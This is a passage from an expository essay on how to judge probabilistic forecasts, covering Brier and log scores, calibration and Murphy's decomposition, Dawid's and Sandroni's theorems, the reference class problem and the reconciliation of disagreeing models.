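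Ben Levinstein, building on mathematical work by Mark Schervish, treats a score as an average of how well a credence would serve in many decisions. Suppose a trader will be offered a ticket that pays a dollar if the mandate survives, at a price anywhere from 0 to 100 cents, with every price equally likely. With a credence of 0.3, she will buy if the price is below 30 cents. If the mandate survives, she misses a profit at higher prices, and her missed profit averaged over all prices is (1 − 0.3)²/2 of a dollar, or 24.5 cents. If it doesn't survive, she loses what she paid for any ticket she bought, and her loss averaged over all prices is 0.3²/2 of a dollar, or 4.5 cents. Each average is half her Brier score for that outcome.

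Giving much more weight to very low and very high prices produces the log score instead. Someone who insures against rare disasters may therefore have reason to prefer the log score, because the premium depends greatly on whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Someone who mostly faces choices near even odds may prefer the Brier score. But the right measure then depends on practical concerns, which Joyce had hoped to exclude.

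### Accuracy as true guesses

Other critics doubt that any of these scores measures accuracy. Horowitz cites Maher and Allan Gibbard, who argue that the scores rest on a conception of value that goes well beyond accuracy, and Selim Berker, who objects to treating beliefs as gambles in which a gain on one claim can make up for a loss on another. The dominance argument involves this kind of trade. If the mandate survives, moving from 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.25 and 0.75 makes the first credence less accurate, and the total improves only because the second credence gains more than the first loses.

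*Guesswork*, a forthcoming book from which Horowitz released two chapters in 2026, offers a theory without this kind of bookkeeping. Suppose you are 75 percent confident that the path home is to the left. If you had to answer "left" or "right" and cared only about answering truly, you should say "left". Horowitz says your credence *licenses* this guess. On her theory, true guesses count in favor of the accuracy of the credences that license them, and false guesses count against it. A question counts only if one of its two options is true and the other false.

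Intrade's 30 percent licensed the guess that the Court would strike down the mandate, and that guess was false. On this one question, Horowitz's theory gives the same verdict as the newspapers. It also shares the weakness of any method based only on which side of 50 percent a forecast is on. If it rains, credences of 0.6 and 0.8 in rain license the same true guess.

Horowitz separates credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in rain by asking more questions. Suppose two people with these credences must choose between "it will rain" and "the coin will land heads", where the coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads. The person at 0.8 should choose rain, and the person at 0.6 should choose heads. If it rains, the first has guessed truly however the coin lands, while the second has done so only if it lands heads. The philosopher Gabrielle Kerbel extends this comparison to coins of every possible weighting.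 If all weightings are equally likely and it rains, the person at 0.6 has an 8 percent chance of guessing falsely and the person at 0.8 has a 2 percent chance. These are again half their Brier scores, so in this case Horowitz's starting point leads back to the measure that Joyce's critics questioned.

The result depends on people having opinions about the coins. Horowitz imagines Tim and Jim, whose only opinions are about whether it will rain. Tim's credence in rain is 0.8 and Jim's is 0.6. These credences license the same guesses, so even if it rains, she can't say that Tim is more accurate overall. She can say only that a credence of 0.8 in a truth, considered apart from whoever holds it, would do at least as well as 0.6 when paired with any credence in a falsehood, and sometimes better.

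A lone credence of 0.8 also fails the magazine test. Horowitz supposes that its holder must choose between the claim and another claim with the opposite truth value, whose credence is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. By the holder's own estimate, 0.8 has a 68 percent chance of leading to a true guess, but 0.9 would have a 73 percent chance. The chance of a false guess equals the expected absolute error, so a credence of 1 would do best. Horowitz can avoid this result only by assuming that rational people have some claim at every level of confidence, an assumption she admits is controversial.

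Horowitz can agree with Joyce that 0.6 was more accurate than 0.3 for the mandate. But her reason depends on other questions, on which the two credences would have led to different guesses. She also doesn't need to say how much more accurate 0.6 was, so she doesn't have to choose between the Brier and log scores.

### The reward for lucky extremism

The main objection to judging single forecasts by closeness is that it rewards recklessness. Before the mandate ruling, one forecaster might have studied the oral arguments and given the mandate a 70 percent chance of surviving. Another, who hadn't read anything but wanted the law to survive, might have said 99 percent. The mandate survived, so the careful forecaster's Brier score would be 0.09 and the reckless one's 0.0001. Their log scores would be 0.36 and 0.01. Any reasonable score would rank them in the same order, because for one yes-or-no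 event, whoever gave the higher probability to what happened always scores better.

Horowitz's theory doesn't avoid the problem. She describes Very Lucky Matthew, who irrationally ignores what he knows about chances but by luck is always more confident of truths than of falsehoods. On every question that counts, he guesses as well as an omniscient person.

Defenders of these theories reply that accuracy measures success, and a person can succeed without being rational. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, state as a fundamental norm that people ought to "minimize the inaccuracy" of their partial beliefs. If this meant getting the lowest possible score once the facts are in, it would require omniscience. In Joyce's version, people should aim for credences that are likely to be accurate in their own best judgment. By that standard, the careful forecaster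 had no reason to say 99 percent, because with a credence of 0.7 she expected a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70 percent and about 0.29 from saying 99.

This reply shows that the careful forecaster did nothing wrong, but not that the reckless one made a mistake. If he was sincere, he expected a score of about 0.01 from saying 99 percent and about 0.09 from saying 70. Each forecaster gave the probability they expected to score best. As Horowitz says of the magazines, recommending yourself is necessary for being trustworthy but not sufficient. To criticize the reckless forecaster, we have to say that nothing he knew supported so much confidence.

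Philosophers disagree about whether that criticism is itself about accuracy. Joyce counts accuracy as one of several virtues of beliefs, along with being well justified. Others think that only accuracy ultimately makes a credence good, so they have to explain why following the evidence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt to do this, which is to derive each rule for responding to evidence separately from the pursuit of accuracy. Christopher Meacham objects that these derivations use different principles of choice, which may conflict.

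Under Hájek's proposal, a credence succeeds by matching the event's chance, so forecasters would not be rewarded for luck. If the mandate had a 70 percent chance of surviving, the careful forecaster who said 70 percent was exactly right whatever the Court did, but no one could have learned that chance from the ruling alone.

Strict propriety also gives only limited protection against exaggeration, because it guarantees that honesty has the lowest expected penalty, not the best chance of winning. Suppose two forecasters both have a credence of 0.7 in an event, and a prize goes to whoever has the better score on that event alone. If one reports 70 percent and the other reports 99, the exaggerator has a 70 percent chance of winning by both their credences. The exaggerator's only disadvantage is a larger penalty if the event doesn't happen, 0.98 on the Brier score against 0.49 for the honest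 forecaster. If events like this one happen 70 percent of the time, repeated exaggeration will bring an average penalty of about 0.29 and honesty one of 0.21, but this difference can't be seen from a single event.

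## Calibration as a property of a forecaster's record

Many people who study forecasting think we should judge a set of forecasts rather than a single probability. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. But we can check whether generals won about 70 percent of all the battles to which they gave a 70 percent chance. On this view, only the set of forecasts as a whole can be called right. *The calibration question* (1984) similarly treats calibration as a characteristic of a person's "entire body of opinion" rather than of an opinion about a particular event.

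### Pooling unlike events

To measure a forecaster's calibration, we take the questions whose outcomes are known and group them by the probability the forecaster gave. We then calculate the proportion of events in each group that happened. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if this proportion equals the forecast in every group. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 0% and 100%, and underconfident ones give probabilities too close to 50%.

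Events given the same probability needn't have anything else in common. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to each of ten events, including an election upset, a storm reaching Florida and a merger between two banks. By her own probabilities, the expected number that will happen is 3, the sum of the ten probabilities, even if some of the events affect others. Dawid points out that the events can be of different kinds, and so can the forecaster's information about them. Her probabilities are compared only with what happened, so nobody has to decide which past mergers resemble this one or believe that the merger has a true chance.

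But pooling also means that calibration can't be used to judge any one forecast. If three of the ten events forecast at 30 percent happen, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, whichever three they are. That is true even if the evidence had made three of the events nearly certain and ruled out the other seven, in which case 30 percent was a poor forecast for all ten.

Some forecasters' records are obviously miscalibrated. Foster and Vohra quote Tetlock's results for pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65 percent chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave a 70 percent chance to bleak ones that happened 12 percent of the time. In the NATO study, 1,894 officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements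 they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they may not reflect how well officials judge when they have time to analyze a real decision.

### Discrimination and Murphy's decomposition

Suppose Forecaster A gives 80 percent to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20 percent to another 50, of which 10 happen. Forecaster B gives 50 percent to all 100. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A is much more useful to anyone who has to decide which events to prepare for.

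The Brier score reflects this difference. In A's first group, the 40 events that happened score 0.2², or 0.04, and the 10 that didn't score 0.8², or 0.64, for an average of 0.16. The second group has the same average because it is the mirror image of the first. B scores 0.5², or 0.25, on every event.

A does better because of *discrimination*, which is how far a forecaster's numbers separate events that happen from events that do not. Meteorologists call it "resolution". In 1973, one of them, Allan Murphy, showed that the mean Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the base uncertainty of the events:

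- Miscalibration is the squared gap between the forecast for a group and the proportion of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between the proportion that happened in a group and the proportion in the whole record, averaged in the same way.
- Base uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the proportion of all the events that happened. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster, and it is greatest when half the events happen.

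In A's two groups, 80 and 20 percent of the events happened, and both rates differ from the overall 50 percent by 0.3. A's discrimination is therefore 0.3², or 0.09, and the mean Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The table also includes Forecaster C, who sorts the events into the same groups as A but assigns them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Mean Brier score |
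|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

C is overconfident and still scores far better than B, who is perfectly calibrated.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the three parts by comparing forecasters like these. If we replace C's numbers with the proportions of events that happened, C's score improves from 0.17 to 0.16, and this improvement is C's miscalibration. Giving every event the overall proportion, as B did, would score 0.25. The difference between this score and C's corrected score is C's discrimination.

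In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting events into bins and labeling each bin with a number. C sorts the events well but labels the bins badly. Statistical correction can repair the labels, but it can't improve discrimination, as Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance on checking weather forecasts. B has put all 100 events in one bin, so changing its label can't help distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

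One can also compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a scoring rule. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call one calibrated forecaster at least as "refined" as another if someone could produce forecasts like the second forecaster's from the first forecaster's alone, perhaps with the help of a random device. A is more refined than B because replacing all of A's numbers with 50 percent produces B's forecasts, while B's forecasts don't contain enough information to recover A's. This method leaves some pairs of forecasters unranked, and a scoring rule can then rank them. DeGroot and Fienberg also warn that the average of two calibrated forecasters may not be calibrated. For example, averaging A's and B's forecasts gives 65 percent to events that happen 80 percent of the time.

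Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied Murphy's decomposition to 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. Most were about one-off events, such as whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The mean Brier score was 0.016 (calibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (outcome variance) = 0.074. The analysts discriminated very well, and their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that calibration would have improved if the unit had changed its 75 percent forecasts to 90 and its 90 percent forecasts to 100. This change would be risky under the log score, because a single miss at 100 percent brings an infinite penalty.

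The result depends partly on which forecasts Mandel and Barnes could score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, often because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. About 16 percent of all the forecasts used words like "could" or "might" instead of numbers. The mean score rose to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave the ambiguous outcomes values between 0 and 1, and to 0.097 when they counted the vague words as 50 percent. Both scores are still good, though low scores can also mean that many of the questions were easy.

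### Noise in a short record

Suppose a forecaster gives 30 percent to each of 20 independent events, and 30 percent is a sound figure for all of them. She should expect six to happen, but there is about a 97.5 percent chance that the count will be somewhere from 2 to 10, so a proportion anywhere from 10 to 50 percent is unremarkable. A count in that range is also weak evidence that 30 percent was the right figure, because if the sound figure were 40 percent, the count would still fall between 2 and 10 about 87 percent of the time.

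For *n* independent events with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the proportion that happen is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is about 10 percentage points for 20 events at 30 percent. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many events, and a 95 percent chance that the proportion falls within two percentage points of 30 percent takes about 2,000.

Very low probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 1 percent probability. If that figure is right, there is a 90 percent chance that none will happen. If the right figure is 5 percent, that chance is 60 percent, and if it is 0.1 percent, the chance is 99 percent. If none of the ten events happens, we therefore have almost no evidence about which figure was best. Even with 100 events at 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none will happen.

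Chance also makes sound forecasters look miscalibrated. With 20 events at 30 percent, luck alone produces an expected squared gap of 0.21/20, or 0.0105, between the forecast and the observed proportion. This is slightly more than Forecaster C's miscalibration. Anyone who corrects a forecaster's numbers to fit such a record will partly be fitting luck. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, scores corrected in this way overestimate how well the forecaster could have done.

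The problem is worst when a forecaster never uses the same number twice. Every group then contains one event, so the proportion that happened is either 0 or 100 percent. Murphy's formula gives such a forecaster the highest possible discrimination, even if the numbers came from a random number generator. Analysts therefore usually group nearby forecasts together, such as all those from 25 to 35 percent. Wider groups reduce the noise, but they can also hide errors that cancel out.

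All these calculations assume that the events are independent. If twenty 30 percent forecasts all depend on whether the same bill passes, it is quite possible that all twenty events or none will happen, and the record is little more informative than a single forecast. The NATO study has a similar weakness, because its 63,130 judgments concern only a little over 250 questions. When hundreds of officials misjudge one statement, they add hundreds of errors but only one outcome. The figure of 57 percent is therefore less precise than it would be with 63,130 independent judgments. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points, especially since all nineteen groups of officials were overconfident and the questions changed over time. Judging the calibration of one official is much harder, since each answered only 30 to 40 questions.

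### Dawid's theorem

Other people can judge a forecaster by calibration. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that forecasters whose probabilities are coherent must also expect themselves to be well calibrated.

Dawid imagines someone who forecasts the next day's rain every evening, after learning whether it rained that day. We can test this forecaster on any set of days, as long as we choose each day using only what the forecaster knew when making the forecast. The set could be all the days with a forecast of about 30 percent, or all the days that followed a wet one. For each set, we compare the average forecast with the proportion of days on which it rained. According to Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to the difference shrinking to zero as the number of days in the set grows without limit.

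The proof relies on a forecaster never expecting her forecast for a given day to be too high or too low. If she thought 30 percent was too low for tomorrow, she would already have given a higher number. By her own probabilities, the gap between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero each day, whatever happened earlier, so the gaps tend to cancel out. The variance of a single gap is at most 1/4, so the variance of the average gap over *n* days is at most 1/(4*n*). Over 10,000 days, the standard deviation of the average gap is at most half a percentage point. Rain on successive days needn't be independent, because each forecast can take the earlier weather into account.

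In his later work on individual risk, Dawid calls calibration a minimal "sanity check". If it fails, something has happened that the forecaster was certain would not happen. Dawid thinks this discredits the whole set of forecasts, because they all come from the same system of probabilities that implied this certainty. But we can't tell from the failure which individual probabilities were at fault.

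In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite future, and asked what would persuade a forecaster that she was miscalibrated. He added that a complete system of probabilities already includes how she would respond to every possible record, so it isn't clear why a bad record should make her abandon it. Dawid's practical answer is to choose in advance some kind of long-run poor calibration that has a probability close to zero under the forecasts, and to doubt the forecasts if it occurs. He admitted that he could find no clear logical principles for applying this rule in detail.

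The theorem also raised a problem for Dawid's own view of rationality. Suppose a forecaster finds that it rained on only 20 percent of the days when she gave a 30 percent chance of rain. It seems sensible for her to say 20 percent the next time she is inclined to say 30. But she already knew her record when she arrived at 30 percent, so she would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid concluded that this correction is incoherent, yet refusing to make it means ignoring strong evidence of error. He wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken".

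Dawid wondered whether some coherent system of probabilities could avoid the conflict by correcting itself well enough never to be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For example, if it stayed dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50 percent or more, and rained whenever it was less, any forecaster who followed a fixed rule would be badly miscalibrated.

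A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing numbers partly at random, so that the weather can't depend on them in this way. Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable random method will almost certainly be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, she could keep her miscalibration very low by reporting the probability of rain it implied, rounded to a number on a fixed list. By the minimax theorem, a single random strategy will do about as well without that knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can therefore pass the ordinary calibration test, although failing it is still a bad sign.

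Dawid makes the test harder by checking calibration on more subsets, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. In a place where wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50 percent will be calibrated over the whole year but not on the odd-numbered days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test based on it, their forecasts must eventually agree. This nearly implies that each event has a right probability, given that information. But the agreement is guaranteed only in the limit, as the number of forecasts grows without end, and there may be no forecasts that pass every test. The result doesn't help decide whether 30 percent was right for the mandate, because there will never be an endless series of similar rulings.

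### Aiming at calibration

Forecasters who know that others will judge them by their calibration may stop reporting what they think. Suppose a forecaster has given four events an 80 percent chance, and three of them happened. She is now almost certain that a fifth will happen. If she reports 80 percent instead of 99 and the event happens, her 80 percent forecasts will have come true exactly four times out of five.

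In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that judging short records by calibration encourages forecasters to hedge, because they can score better by relying on the predictable frequency of a large, mixed group of events than by using everything they know about each one.

A forecaster can sometimes lower her expected miscalibration by hiding what she knows about which events are more likely. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in each of five events and 0.2 in each of another five, and all ten are independent. If she reports these numbers, she will have two groups of five events, and her expected miscalibration is 0.16/5, or 0.032. If she reports 50 percent for all ten, she will have one group in which she expects half the events to happen, and her expected miscalibration falls by half, to 0.016.

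Miscalibration on its own is therefore not a strictly proper score, but the full Brier score is, and using it removes the incentive to hedge in this way. The forecaster expects a mean Brier score of 0.16 if she reports her real credences and 0.25 if she reports 50 percent for everything.

Trying to improve calibration can be worthwhile despite the temptation to hedge. In the NATO study, two minutes of training significantly reduced officials' overconfidence and made their judgments more accurate. Even without training, 96 percent of the participants would have done better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) were more doubtful about training, warning in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

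## Whether a good record vouches for the next forecast

Suppose a forecaster's 30 percent forecasts have come true 30 percent of the time over many years, and she now gives the mandate a 30 percent chance of surviving. Her record describes the whole group of events she puts at 30 percent, so it doesn't guarantee that 30 percent is about right for this one. People make that inference whenever they trust someone because of a track record, and often they are sensible to do so.

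### The reference class problem

Suppose she has made 100 forecasts at 30 percent, 50 about storms and 50 about court rulings. The event she forecast happened in 5 of the storm cases and 25 of the court cases. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 events happened, but the court outcomes she put at 30 percent happened half the time. Anyone who knows this should give the mandate better odds than she does. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) describes a bank whose forecasts have the same fault. Its estimates of credit risk are sound on average but too high for one sex, so it unfairly refuses loans to people of that sex.

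Looking only at her record on courts doesn't solve the problem, because court cases differ too. Perhaps eight of the 50 were before the Supreme Court, and her forecasts came true in two of those. The justices may have sounded hostile in three of the eight, and none of her forecasts in those three came true. Her record then supports a figure of 30, 50, 25 or 0 percent, depending on which past forecasts we count. The cases in the narrower groups are more like the mandate case, but there are too few of them to give a reliable figure.

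This is the *reference class problem*. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement that a single event belongs to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". The problem usually arises when someone, such as Alice's insurer, estimates a probability from past events. Relying on a forecaster's record doesn't avoid it, because "events to which she gave 30 percent" is another reference class.

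Dawid asks whether adding detail about an event would eventually lead to a single right probability. He finds little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to gather because each added detail leaves fewer matching cases.

Even if an event could be repeated without limit, its long-run frequency might not be the right probability to give it at the start. Suppose Karl, Dawid's statistics student, may retake his exam as often as he likes. Each failure makes him less confident and so more likely to fail again, while each pass does the opposite. Dawid compares this to an urn with one red ball and one green. Whenever we draw a ball, we put it back with another of the same color. The long-run proportion of red draws is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the early draws go. But the chance of red on the first draw is one half, so the proportion that eventually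 emerges would have been the wrong number to use at the start.

### Calibration without knowledge

A calibrated record doesn't show that a forecaster is knowledgeable, because she can achieve one without knowledge by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The economist Luciano Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, presents a simple version of their method with only two forecasts of rain, 25 and 75 percent. The forecaster aims for rain to fall on at most half of her 25 percent days and at least half of her 75 percent days.

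She keeps two running totals. Her *excess* is the number of 25 percent days on which it rained, minus half the number of 25 percent days. Her *deficit* is half the number of 75 percent days, minus the number of those on which it rained. A positive total means that she is missing her aim. Each evening she chooses a forecast as follows:

1. If her deficit is zero or less, she says 75 percent. Even if tomorrow is dry, her deficit will be at most one half.
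2. If her deficit is positive but her excess is zero or less, she says 25 percent, for the same reason.
3. If both are positive, she chooses at random. The probability that she says 25 percent is her deficit divided by the sum of the two totals.

Suppose her excess is 3 and her deficit is 4, so she says 25 percent with probability 4/7 and 75 percent otherwise. If she says 25, her excess rises to 3.5 if it rains and falls to 2.5 if it stays dry. If she says 75, her deficit falls to 3.5 if it rains and rises to 4.5 if it stays dry. We can measure her overall error by adding the squares of the two totals, which gives 9 + 16 = 25 today. Its expected value tomorrow is 25.25 whether or not it rains.

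She weights the random choice so that neither kind of weather can do more damage than the other. If we count only positive totals, the expected error never grows by more than a quarter a day, so after *n* days it is at most *n*/4. Each total is typically no more than about √*n*/2. After 10,000 days that is 50 days, or half a percent of the record. This holds even if the weather depends on her earlier forecasts, as long as it doesn't depend on tonight's random choice. With a longer list of more closely spaced numbers, she can make her forecasts match the frequencies as closely as she likes.

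This forecaster uses only the record of whether it rained on earlier days, and on many evenings she picks her forecast at random. Her record still gives the impression that her 75 percent forecasts mean something. Calibrated forecasters do not generally bluff like this. But Tetlock's pundits knew a great deal about politics and were badly calibrated, so a forecaster can have either knowledge or calibration without the other.

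### What a test of one forecaster can't detect

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that no test of a broad kind can reliably expose a forecaster who is bluffing. Each such test passes or fails one forecaster based on their probabilities and the outcomes up to some date. Someone who knows the true probabilities must have at least, say, a 95 percent chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. A person who knows the test but nothing about the events can then choose forecasts at random in a way that gives them practically the same chance of passing, whatever happens.

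A test based on one event shows how much fairness to experts limits the tester. If the tester failed everyone who said 30 percent when the event happened, an expert who rightly said 30 percent would fail 30 percent of the time. If the tester failed them when it didn't happen, that expert would fail 70 percent of the time. A fair tester must therefore pass a forecast of 30 percent either way. The same is true of 50 percent, so someone who knows nothing about the event can pass by saying 50 percent.

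With many events, Sandroni's proof uses the same kind of minimax argument as the calibration result. A bluffer who knew the process generating the outcomes could pass 95 percent of the time by reporting the true probabilities, so some random strategy passes practically as often without that knowledge. Foster and Vohra add that keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester, because a bluffer can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones.

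Testers can escape this result by giving up one of its assumptions, but each escape has a cost:

- Some tests can fail a bluffer after a finite time but never finally pass anyone. The bluffer may survive for an extremely long time before failing.
- Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors. A bluffer can pass only by factoring such numbers, for which nobody knows a fast method. The test works because the bluffer has limited computing power.
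- A tester can assume that the events follow patterns that people can learn from data, and ask forecasters to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp predictions. This test relies on knowledge of the events as well as on the record.

Strictly proper scores don't solve the problem on their own either. If every event in a set has a true chance of 30 percent, the best mean Brier score anyone can expect is 0.21. The same score would be poor for a set of events where a well-informed person could have foreseen most of the outcomes. So a tester who doesn't know how predictable the events were can't set a pass mark.

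### Calibration for each individual

Zhao and colleagues studied a stricter standard, *individual calibration*, which requires a forecaster to be calibrated for every individual case. They worked with forecasts of quantities, such as how much money a bank will lose on a loan. If a forecaster is calibrated only on average, half of all losses fall below the medians forecast for them. Under individual calibration, the loss on each loan would have a 50 percent chance of falling below the median forecast for that loan, and likewise for the other percentiles.

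They proved that no finite amount of data can verify this for a deterministic forecaster, one who always gives the same forecast for the same information. Suppose no two borrowers are exactly alike, and a tester has some chance of approving the forecaster. Then there is another possible world in which the tester is at least as likely to approve the forecaster, even though the forecasts are badly miscalibrated for practically every borrower. In that world, each borrower's loss could be fixed in advance, as God fixes the rainy days in the example from Roth and colleagues. With only one outcome for each borrower, the tester can't tell a fixed loss from a random one.

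The proof does not cover yes-or-no events like the mandate ruling, but the same difficulty arises because each such event also has only one outcome. Zhao and Ermon (2021) note in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* that a medical service whose predictions are accurate for 70 percent of patients may be accurate for Alice and not for Bob, or the other way round.

Someone who forecasts quantities, such as losses on loans, can achieve individual calibration by randomizing her forecasts. If she draws her median for a loan at random in a suitable way, it has a 50% chance of exceeding the actual loss, even if that loss is already fixed. But that chance comes from her random draw, not from anything about the borrower. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this property is weaker and that even useless forecasts can have it, so they also require the forecasts to be precise.

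### Setting two forecasters against each other

These negative results concern one forecaster at a time, but two forecasters who disagree can supply evidence about each other. Suppose one says 30 percent and the other says 60 percent on each of 100 independent questions, and 57 of the events happen. Each may be well calibrated over all her forecasts, but 30 percent was clearly too low on these questions, since luck would rarely move the proportion more than about 9 points away from 30 percent.

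Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart turned this idea into a test called *cross-calibration*, which groups questions by what both forecasters said. An expert will probably pass, but a bluffer can't be sure of passing because he doesn't know in advance what his rival will say. According to Foster and Vohra, however, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found that if none of the forecasters is an expert, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating. So a comparison can show which of two forecasters knows more, but not that either is well informed.

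The person using the forecasts can also learn from these groups. When one forecaster says 30 percent and the other says 60, the user can look at past events that got the same two forecasts and use the proportion that happened as a new forecast. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that in the long run this scores at least as well as either forecaster would if her calibration were perfectly corrected. Their proof covers the Brier score and many other proper scores, but not the log score. The method needs a lot of data. If both forecasters use only multiples of 10 percent from 0 to 100, there are 121 possible pairs, and many will have few or no past events.

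Roth and colleagues developed a procedure for two models that give a probability for every member of a population, such as every borrower's chance of default. It works as follows:

1. Find the cases on which the models differ by more than some chosen amount, say ten percentage points. Separate those where model A is higher from those where model B is higher, so that the differences can't cancel out.
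2. In the group that shows the larger error, compare each model's average forecast with the proportion of events that happened. The two averages are more than ten points apart, so at least one must be more than five points from that proportion.
3. Move all of that model's forecasts in the group up or down by the size of its average error.
4. Repeat until the models differ substantially on only a small share of cases.

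Suppose A gives 200 borrowers a 30 percent chance of default, B gives them 50 percent, and 92 (46 percent) default. A was 16 points too low, far more than luck is likely to explain. Raising A's forecasts to 46 percent lowers its mean Brier score on these borrowers by 0.16², or about 0.026. Every correction lowers one model's score by at least a certain amount, and no score can fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. Two people who accept the same data therefore can't go on disagreeing about most individual probabilities while each insists that their own model can't be improved.

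Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five datasets, including one on criminal reoffending and one on German borrowers. They took pairs of similarly accurate models that disagreed about individuals. After fairly few corrections, the models in each pair gave almost identical predictions.

Agreement doesn't make the predictions true, though. If both models give 30 percent to a group in which half the events happen, the procedure has no disagreement to correct and leaves the error in place. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reports this weakness in its own version of the procedure and adds a separate check that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of the most similar known cases. That check can catch a shared error, but someone has to decide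 what counts as similar, which is the reference class problem again.

The procedure also doesn't settle every individual case. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who belongs to the 1 percent of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can't say what Kasey's true probability is. But such cases are rare enough that an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favors the person. Two traders who gave the mandate 30 and 60 percent are in a worse position, because unless they have also disagreed about many similar rulings, there is no group of cases on which to test them.

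### Trusting the method

Höltgen argues that we should think about the method that produced a forecast rather than look for the probability of a single event. For Höltgen, a *prediction method* selects some features of a situation and applies a rule that turns them into a probability. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. They had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Other doctors might have used other features and given a different figure. Höltgen thinks Jolie could call 87 percent her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method.

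Höltgen therefore treats the reference class problem as a choice, in which people should use whichever method is likely to be calibrated on the events that matter to them. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a nuisance and getting wet is three times as bad, it makes sense to take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. If the forecasts are calibrated at each number, this rule will do at least as well over the whole period as any other cut-off. Foster and Hart prove more generally that, as long as the stakes are bounded, someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have gained in the long run by systematically reading them differently, for instance by treating every 30 percent as 40 percent.

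These benefits accrue over many decisions. A patient who must choose a cancer treatment once can't count on errors averaging out, and Höltgen suggests that more caution may be sensible in such cases. Zhao and Ermon instead propose a kind of insurance. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 dollars to a patient if it works and costs her 2 dollars if it doesn't, and a medical service gives it a 50 percent chance of working. Her expected gain at that figure is 4 dollars. The service offers her a bet in which she pays it 6 dollars if the treatment works and receives 6 dollars if it doesn't. She now gains exactly 4 dollars either way, even if the right figure for her was 10 percent. The service bears the risk, and Zhao and Ermon show how it can adjust its forecasts so that its average loss shrinks toward zero, even if some customers know more than it does. The patient can then safely act on the forecast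 without anyone showing that it was right.

Whether a good record will continue depends on how similar the new questions are to the old ones. Höltgen calculates how often a sample of past forecasts would be misleading if it were a random draw from a larger set. If a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on average over the whole set, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 forecasts would show an average error below 5 points. For samples of 500, the figure is at most 0.4 percent. But the next question may not come from the same set. A long record on court rulings supports a forecast about another ruling much better than it supports one about a war or a catastrophe caused by AI.

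Two forecasters can have excellent records on similar questions and still give different probabilities for the next one. A forecaster who always says 50 percent and a better-informed one who says either 80 or 20 can both be perfectly calibrated on the same rulings while disagreeing about every one. Dawid explains that each can be right relative to the information she uses, and that the better-informed forecaster's numbers average out to the other's 50 percent.

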